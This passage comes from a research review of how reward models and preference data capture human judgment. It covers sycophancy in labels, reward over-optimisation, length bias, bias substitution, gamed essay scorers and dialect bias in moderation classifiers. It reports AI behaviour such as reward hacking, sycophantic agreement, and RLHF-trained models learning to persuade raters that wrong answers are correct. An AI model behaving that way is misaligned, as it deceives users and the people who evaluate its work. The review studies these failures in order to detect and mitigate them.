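5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It keeps the $n$ principles with the largest surplus of correct votes over incorrect ones.

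On small artificial datasets built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, ICAI produced constitutions that often closely matched the rules. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons labelled by humans, a judge following a constitution did only about as well as a judge told simply to pick the better response. The constitution put the standard into readable form, but there is no sign that it gave the judge any new information.

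Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the labels. The judge matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. So a constitution can override a judge's default choices, although a single instruction to pick the worse response might have had much the same effect.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of the extracted principles were too specific to be useful. One was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. On artificial data built from five principles, the original extraction method reproduced 92% of the choices. On real harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF it reproduced 60.65%, and two improved versions did no better. A constitution about irrelevant topics such as cats and dogs reproduced 56.6% of the same comparisons, so the extracted principles added only about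 four percentage points.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that such a constitution is not yet a decision rule. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity, ICAI leaves the judge to decide between them. The paper tests how much this matters by keeping the principles fixed and changing how they are combined. Across three datasets and six language models, a judge that read the whole constitution reproduced 64.5% of choices, while a simple majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7%. The two methods gave the same answer only 73% of the time. Some of the judge's accuracy may therefore come from preferences of its own that are not in the constitution.

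Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged the pair twice. Constitutions with quite different content can reproduce the labels equally well, so reproducing them well doesn't show that a constitution contains the raters' actual criteria.

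Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using cases where they had failed. Majority voting then reached 64.6% accuracy, close to the judge's 65.5%, and the two agreed 78% of the time. This makes the constitution a more faithful explanation, because a reader can check a vote count. But these changes improved the judge's accuracy by only about one point and did little to reduce disagreement between models.

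Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with their own method on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. ICAI missed LMArena voters' preferences for formatting and for unsafe answers, and tended to produce broad principles about being clear or answering directly. But 21 of ICAI's principles remained significant when both sets were in the same regression, so ICAI had found some things that their method missed.

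### Measuring a fixed list of traits

Methods that discover new features for every dataset make datasets hard to compare. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that can check each dataset for a standard list of traits. For each pair of responses, a language model marks which one shows more of a trait, such as confidence. The toolkit calculates Cohen's kappa between these marks and the human choices, and multiplies it by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses. The result, called strength, ranges from −1 to 1.

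On LMArena, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and −0.05 for refusing. The figure for refusing is not directly comparable with Movva and colleagues' 31 points, because strength counts a trait for less when it is rarely relevant. A response that refuses is much less likely to be preferred when the other does not, but such pairs are uncommon, so the figure is small. Strength is also not adjusted for length, so part of the figure for formatting may reflect verbosity.

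In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same responses. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules. If so, replacing experts with a language-model judge could make labels more consistent but also tie them more closely to length.

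### Do preference data reward sycophancy?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues used their regression on HH-RLHF to test whether raters' choices reward it. With the other features held constant, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This feature was consistently among the most predictive, though no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the reason all five assistants they tested were sycophantic.

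Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong or the matter calls for some resistance. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model assess both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

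| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters favoured agreement overall, but in HH-RLHF they favoured it much less when a moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. When more was at stake, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in LMArena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

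The instructions may account for some of these differences. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request, LMArena's users voted for whichever they liked, and Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. But the prompts and responses also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, which left raters little chance to express a preference for or against agreeableness. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable response won 52% of the time there and 59% in each of the other datasets.

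The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that HH-RLHF rewards agreement, and the largest figure in the table is for LMArena voters favouring agreement with invalid moral claims, as the simple story predicts. Even if raters reward agreement only when it is appropriate, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, because if most users' claims are valid, agreeing with the user usually coincides with being right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend checking and rebalancing the data by type of claim before training.

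The question raters are asked also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking the same people which chatbot gave the most useful advice might therefore have produced different labels.

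*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training on the labels makes models sycophantic, testing three open models after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, every score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

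This is good evidence against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't settle what human comparisons reward. The preference labels for Tülu 3, one of the three models, came from GPT-4o. Human preferences could also have had an indirect influence if some of the example responses came from older chatbots trained on human comparisons. Yang and colleagues recommend screening the data for sycophancy at every stage.

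Screening preference data for an unwanted feature may not catch everything that teaches it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined data in which 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The model trained on these pairs still picked up sycophantic agreement, apparently from small differences spread across the whole dataset. A regression of the labels on agreement would have suggested that the data discouraged it.

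## Experiments on reward models: altered responses and training against the score

A model can learn to produce a feature even when the preference labels appear to discourage it, so researchers have to test the trained model as well as the data. They can edit one feature of a response and see whether the reward model's score changes, or train a policy on that score and see what it learns to write.

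### Editing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models and people judge five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer to contain more of the feature. This rewrite might also differ from the original in other ways, such as polish, so GPT-4o rewrote it again to take the feature back out. The two rewrites should share any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored each pair of rewrites, and three people judged it.

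The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges, who in this case were the paper's authors because the questions required specialist knowledge.

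A reward model's strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may share it. The reward models chose the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the version that agreed more with the user slightly less often than people did. Three language-model judges chose that version 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

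The jargon result looks like confounding. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary responses may often come with expertise, which raters like. In the edited pairs, both versions should contain the same expertise, and most people preferred the plainer one. However, different people judged the two sets, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

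The edits sometimes changed more than the intended attribute. In the paper's example, the lengthened answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model that preferred it might have been rewarding the extra information rather than the length.

On average, the reward models differed from the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. Some difference is unavoidable, because individual annotators also differed from the majority. For agreement with the user, the reward models differed from the majority in 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 26% for individual annotators. For lists, the reward models differed in 12.6% of pairs, compared with about 19% for individual annotators, whose own votes counted towards the majority.

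Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response, and retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell by 6.9 percentage points, to 32.5%.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
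|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The method always puts the feature in the losing response, so it can only lower the score a model gives the feature. That helps when the model overvalues a feature, but it can do harm when the model already matches people, as it did for lists. A developer therefore needs human judgments of edited pairs before deciding what to correct. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed after the repairs, but the researchers did not train a policy on the repaired models.

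### Labels that a reward model resists

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for labels that a reward model fails to learn. They examined a small open reward model, with 435 million parameters, before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. Training raised its agreement with that dataset's human labels from 57% to 74%. In the other 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the rejected response the higher score. In 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the label before training but not after.

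The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. The labels indicated no preference in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked incorrectly both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the resistance is partly due to noisy human labels.

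That is plausible, but the two language models could also share a preference that the raters lacked. HH-RLHF also has hidden context. A rater judging helpfulness may have correctly chosen a response that a model assessing harm would reject. Asking new raters to judge the resisted pairs under the original instructions would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the 26% is an upper limit on how often the reward model failed to learn a sound label from this data.

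The reward model learned much of what its developers intended. Before training, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones with other features held constant, and afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher. But its rankings depended somewhat on tone. When the researchers had another model restyle a sample of responses without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell by 3 points. The odds of a new error rose by 13% if the rewriting made the preferred response less positive in tone.

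### Creative writing

Creative writing should be a hard test for reward models, since they can't succeed just by spotting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test made of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, all written by language models. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

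The test compared ordinary reward models, which output only a score, with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, and with language-model judges.

| Type of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Range for one model in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |
| Language-model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |

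Reward models score up to 95% on RewardBench, which has many questions about safety and correctness. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning. Their evidence about reasoning is weak. The 81.8% they highlight is one generative model's score on English, while the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. Language-model judges with special reasoning abilities also did no better than those without.

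Noisy labels can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because no model could get 81.8% of 1,200 pairs right if the labels were random. The labels must follow some pattern that most of the models missed, but that pattern may not be good writing. Despite the check on length, the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, so a model might have done well partly by favouring longer texts. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed or whether other readers would make the same choices. If new readers matched 90% of the labels, the low scores would be good evidence that those models lack taste, but a match of only 60% would mean the best model had probably learned something other than quality.

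Other details make the average for ordinary reward models hard to interpret. One of the four was built to assess mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which may be a copying error. The largest differences between genres could be due to chance. Accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2% to 90%, but nearly all the scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only about 11 poems to judge.

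The results show that these reward models had not learned the annotators' standard. They leave open whether comparisons can teach it, because Ying and colleagues did not train a reward model on comparisons of creative writing.

### Over-optimisation

Even a reward model that ranks ordinary responses well may become unreliable as a policy learns to raise its score. Measuring this with human raters is expensive because it takes many judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the result.

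They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-N* sampling, in which a policy writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets the rate at which over-optimisation sets in. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, it would peak at $d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of N ≈ 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted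 results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\beta \log d$ replaces $\beta d$.

Random error in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but would not usually make it fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

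Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise more.

Using a gold model lets researchers trace the whole curve and isolate the proxy's errors, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. But this excludes the harm done by mistaken labels, such as those for the grasping robot. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. The gold model also applies a consistent standard that, by design, a similar language model can represent, which may not be true of a tacit human standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a true score can rise and then fall, but it can't show where the peak would be with human raters.

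Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. The proof treats the quality of each response as independent, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models generalise. Even so, a law of this form closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

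The same problem occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### How much of the gain is length?

Length, a possible confounder in *Beyond Correctness*, can account for most of the improvement in score during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between dialogue responses (RLCD). They grouped responses by length, in steps of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured how much scores rose within each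 group. They also trained policies rewarded only for approaching a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after standard training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

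The win rates are against the starting policy. The 2% figure is uncertain because responses grew so much longer that few could be compared with earlier ones of the same length. When a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

The judges' preferences on WebGPT depended on more than length. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens per response and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy produced longer responses, averaging 141 tokens, but won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy discouraged repetitive padding, so the trained policy lengthened its responses by adding useful description.

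Length was therefore partly a sign of real quality. But the learned reward models should have captured much more than length, and the policies trained on them won no more often than policies trained on a formula based on length. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have been biased towards length themselves. Training the reward model on WebGPT data balanced for length lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which also suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

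### Answers that persuade raters

Gao and colleagues could not study policies that mislead the raters themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied them using two tasks with known right answers: difficult reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct.

RLHF made the models better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18.3 for programming. Nobody had designed the training to produce misleading answers. For reading comprehension, the reward came from a model based on Chatbot Arena votes, an ordinary source of preference data.

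Unlike in the Pong experiment, new comparisons would not fix the problem, because raters with the same limits would approve the misleading answers again. Giving them more time or better tools for checking answers might help, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

### How selection amplifies a feature

A policy can learn a behaviour that nobody meant to reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that selecting responses by reward makes a feature more common if it tends to occur in the highest-scoring responses.

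Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and 30% of a policy's responses agree with it. A randomly chosen agreeing response outscores a randomly chosen correcting one 60% of the time. If the policy writes two responses, both agree in 9% of cases and both correct the user in 49%, so choosing between them makes no difference to agreement. One of each occurs in the other 42%, and the agreeing response wins 60% of those contests. The share of final responses that agree is therefore

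$$0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.6 = 0.342$$

To extend this to more responses, suppose the share that agree rises linearly with rank, from 17.4% among the lowest-scoring responses to 42.6% among the highest-scoring, which fits the 30% and 60% above. On average, the best of N responses ranks $N/(N+1)$ of the way up the scale, so the share that agree is $0.174 + 0.252N/(N+1)$.

| Responses to choose from (N) | Share of selected responses that agree |
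|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 34.2% |
| 4 | 37.6% |
| 16 | 41.1% |
| 64 | 42.2% |

Shapira and colleagues' general formula for the increase is

$$N \operatorname{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$$

where $g$ is 1 if a response agrees and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is its rank by score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with two responses, the covariance is 0.021, and doubling it gives the increase of 4.2 percentage points. A similar formula covers reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

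The formula applies whatever the reason agreement and reward go together. It also applies to length, lists or a turn of phrase, including features that don't affect the score but tend to accompany ones that do. Because it applies to real quality too, an increase in a feature during training doesn't prove reward hacking. If the starting policy always corrects the user, there is no agreement to amplify. Under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing responses with exceptional scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

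The reward model need not favour agreement just because raters usually do. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs that set agreement against correction, but only 1% of the time in the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average difference in score is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so correcting responses score slightly higher on average. In theory, then, a small number of pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer correction can offset a mild general preference for agreement.

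Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This may help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of the comparisons in the study by Yang and colleagues.

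Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and judge the responses, because they may believe the mistakes in their own prompts. They did not test this, but it would matter for companies that collect comparisons from their users.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model overvalues length, a developer can subtract a penalty for each token, but the policy may then come to rely on other features that correlate with high scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with no length penalty, a smaller penalty and a larger one, four times each.

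| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not clearly change either. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. This explanation is reasonable, but the increase in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, so shortening the answers may also have reduced accuracy in some other way.

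The usual tests of a repaired reward model would miss such a failure, because they use a fixed set of responses and the policy produces different ones as it trains. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases in which the reward model, the repair and every result on the fixed set are identical. Only the starting policy differs, so even knowing the true reward of every response in the fixed set would not distinguish the cases. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but acquires another bias, one swaps the old bias for a new one without improving, and one gets worse.

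A published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a whole set of responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most recent reward models tested all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. In one test, using a corrected reward model to select answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

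Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though two of those results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Twelve others reported that the resulting policies improved but did not adequately check for new biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure whether the policies improved. The methods in these 25 papers may still have worked, but the evidence is not enough to be sure.

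### Choosing a mitigation

Limiting optimisation is the most general protection, because a developer can do it without knowing which features the reward model overvalues. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy. Stopping early can also give up real improvement.

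Training a new reward model on fresh comparisons can make further optimisation safer. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if each new reward model is as good as the last. However, fresh comparisons would not correct mistakes that raters keep making.

Targeted corrections are useful when human judgments show a clear mismatch, as they did for jargon and vagueness. Length is harder to correct because it sometimes reflects real quality. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to reinforcement learning that made responses shorter than standard training did, but every change lowered the reward, and some stopped the policy from learning at all. In direct training on comparisons, a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

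For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement. A policy could learn to avoid explicit agreement while supporting the belief through selective framing. The paper does not test the penalty in training.

Specialised measures can help with qualities that are easy to name. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) found that a translation metric with 550 million parameters chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, but from Chinese to English the metric scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. Such measures help less when raters cannot state the standard. Replacing the reward model with a written rubric gives the policy another score to exploit.

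Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction by optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward model. The developer should check the results for length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a separate measure of quality. When the standard is tacit, that measure has to include people's judgments of the new responses, and the raters need enough time to find errors that a persuasive answer might hide.

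## Observations of systems in use: essay scorers, moderation filters and chat assistants

Schools, websites and software companies were using trained models in place of human judgment long before anyone trained a reward model. Observations of systems in use show how such models affect students and users, though the cause of a result is often unclear.

### Page's essay grader

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began work on grading essays by computer in December 1964. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguishes between *trins* and *proxes*. A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

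In the first trial, at least four teachers graded the overall quality of each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each. As in Hoffman's method, a regression then found the weighted sum of these measurements that best predicted the teachers' grades. The table gives the weights of six proxes, each measured in standard deviations from its average.

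| Prox | Correlation with grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |

The predictions correlated at 0.71 with the grades, so they accounted for about half of the variation. By Hoffman's measure of relative weight, three proxes contributed 64% of that half: essay length, average word length and variation in word length.

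Page also fitted the weights to 138 essays, then used them to grade 138 essays by other students. Four people graded the second set too. The correlation between any two of the five judges (the four people and the computer) was between 0.44 and 0.61. Page concluded that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell which judge was the computer.

To test critics' claim that a computer might grade mechanics but could never recognise originality, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays for creativity, mechanics and three other traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. After a correction for the large number of proxes, the formula's predictions correlated slightly better with the ratings of creativity (0.66) than with those of mechanics (0.64). The teachers agreed less about creativity, so adjusting for disagreement widens the difference. The estimated correlation with perfectly reliable ratings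 is $0.66/\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.78$ for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics.

This answers the critics only if the goal is to predict teachers' ratings. None of the 30 proxes measures an idea. Perhaps the teachers found fluent writers creative, or formed an overall impression of each essay that influenced every rating. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored order. Shuffling an essay's sentences would not have changed the grade it received from these proxes, but this did little harm while students were writing for teachers.

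Page kept developing the method for decades. Education Week (1995) reported on a later program tuned on 1,014 essays from a test that 33 states used to license teachers. Raters tended to give longer essays higher scores, so length was still useful for predicting their scores.

### Nonsense essays with high scores

Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the BABEL Generator to challenge essay scorers. It produces grammatical, keyword-filled essays that make almost no sense. According to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, one essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a writing tutor that shares its scoring technology with the Graduate Management Admission Test. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that its essays received consistently high scores on every platform tested. These included the testing company ETS's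 e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE).

Perelman then exploited e-rater's tendency to score longer essays higher. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center describes how he generated two essays from the same prompt words and shuffled their sentences together. The software still gave high scores. It gave higher scores for long, rare words and missed some glaring grammatical errors.

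Defenders of automated scoring reply that its scores agree with human scores on the essays people actually write. A 2012 University of Akron study, which Business Insider also cites, found little difference between machine and human grades across large batches of essays. ETS researchers treat nonsense essays as a form of cheating that software can learn to detect, with new detectors added as new tricks appear. They had also tested the effect of swapping in longer and rarer words and found only a modest gain in scores, but they replaced just 5% of the words.

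Both sides can be right, because length and vocabulary tend to accompany quality in ordinary essays but not in BABEL's. BABEL shows that an essay can score high without meaning anything, but not how many real students received the wrong score or whether students began to pad their essays because a machine would read them. Testing for padding would require comparing the writing of similar students who expected different graders.

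A human second reader would presumably catch a nonsensical BABEL essay, but is less likely to catch padding in a coherent one, because human raters also tend to reward length. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on plans for Australia's national school tests, Perelman also cites evidence that software could not replicate human markers on open-ended prompts.

### Dialect and hate speech

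Essay raters know they are reading a student's answer to a set question, but people who label tweets for hate-speech classifiers often see a few words with no indication of who wrote them or to whom. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) investigated how this missing context affects the labelling of tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak.

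"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" used vocabulary to estimate the dialect of each tweet in two widely used datasets. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). The paper then trained a classifier on each dataset and examined its false positives.

| Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
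|---|---|---|
| Marks an inoffensive tweet as offensive (first dataset) | 46% | 9% |
| Marks a non-abusive tweet as abusive (second dataset) | 26% | 4.5% |

Perspective, Google's public toxicity scorer, had similar trouble. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

The error rates in the table are measured against the human labels. If annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, a classifier that copied their mistake would be counted as correct, and the real rate of false alarms would be higher than the table shows. But the correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets in the dialect might have contained more real insults, particularly if the people who built a dataset had searched for offensive words.

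Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and prompted others to consider the author's likely race. Both groups were significantly less likely than a control group to call a tweet in African American English offensive. Some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced, so the lower rate is not necessarily the correct one. Still, the experiment shows that the labels depended on whether annotators had information that the labelling task normally left out. Because they could use that information as soon as they had it, this is a case of missing context more than of a tacit standard.

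The problem persists in newer models. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on matched texts in African American and mainstream American English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American English texts. They often scored those texts below the mainstream versions, and they favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in the dialect. Some of the texts were machine translations, which a reward model might reasonably mark down if they were awkward, but others were written by people. The study found a bias in the scores but did not trace it to particular raters or measure its effect on users. Moderators can now use classifiers that take a written policy as input. The policy could include an instruction about dialect, but the classifier would still have to recognise the dialect and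 apply the instruction.

### What counts as high-quality text

Language-model developers also use classifiers to choose which web pages a model learns from. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, released in 2020, without asking raters to label pages for quality. It used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted as examples of good text, and unfiltered web pages as the contrast. The classifier gave each new page a score $s$ between 0 and 1. OpenAI then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the page if the number exceeded $1 - s$, which means that

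$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

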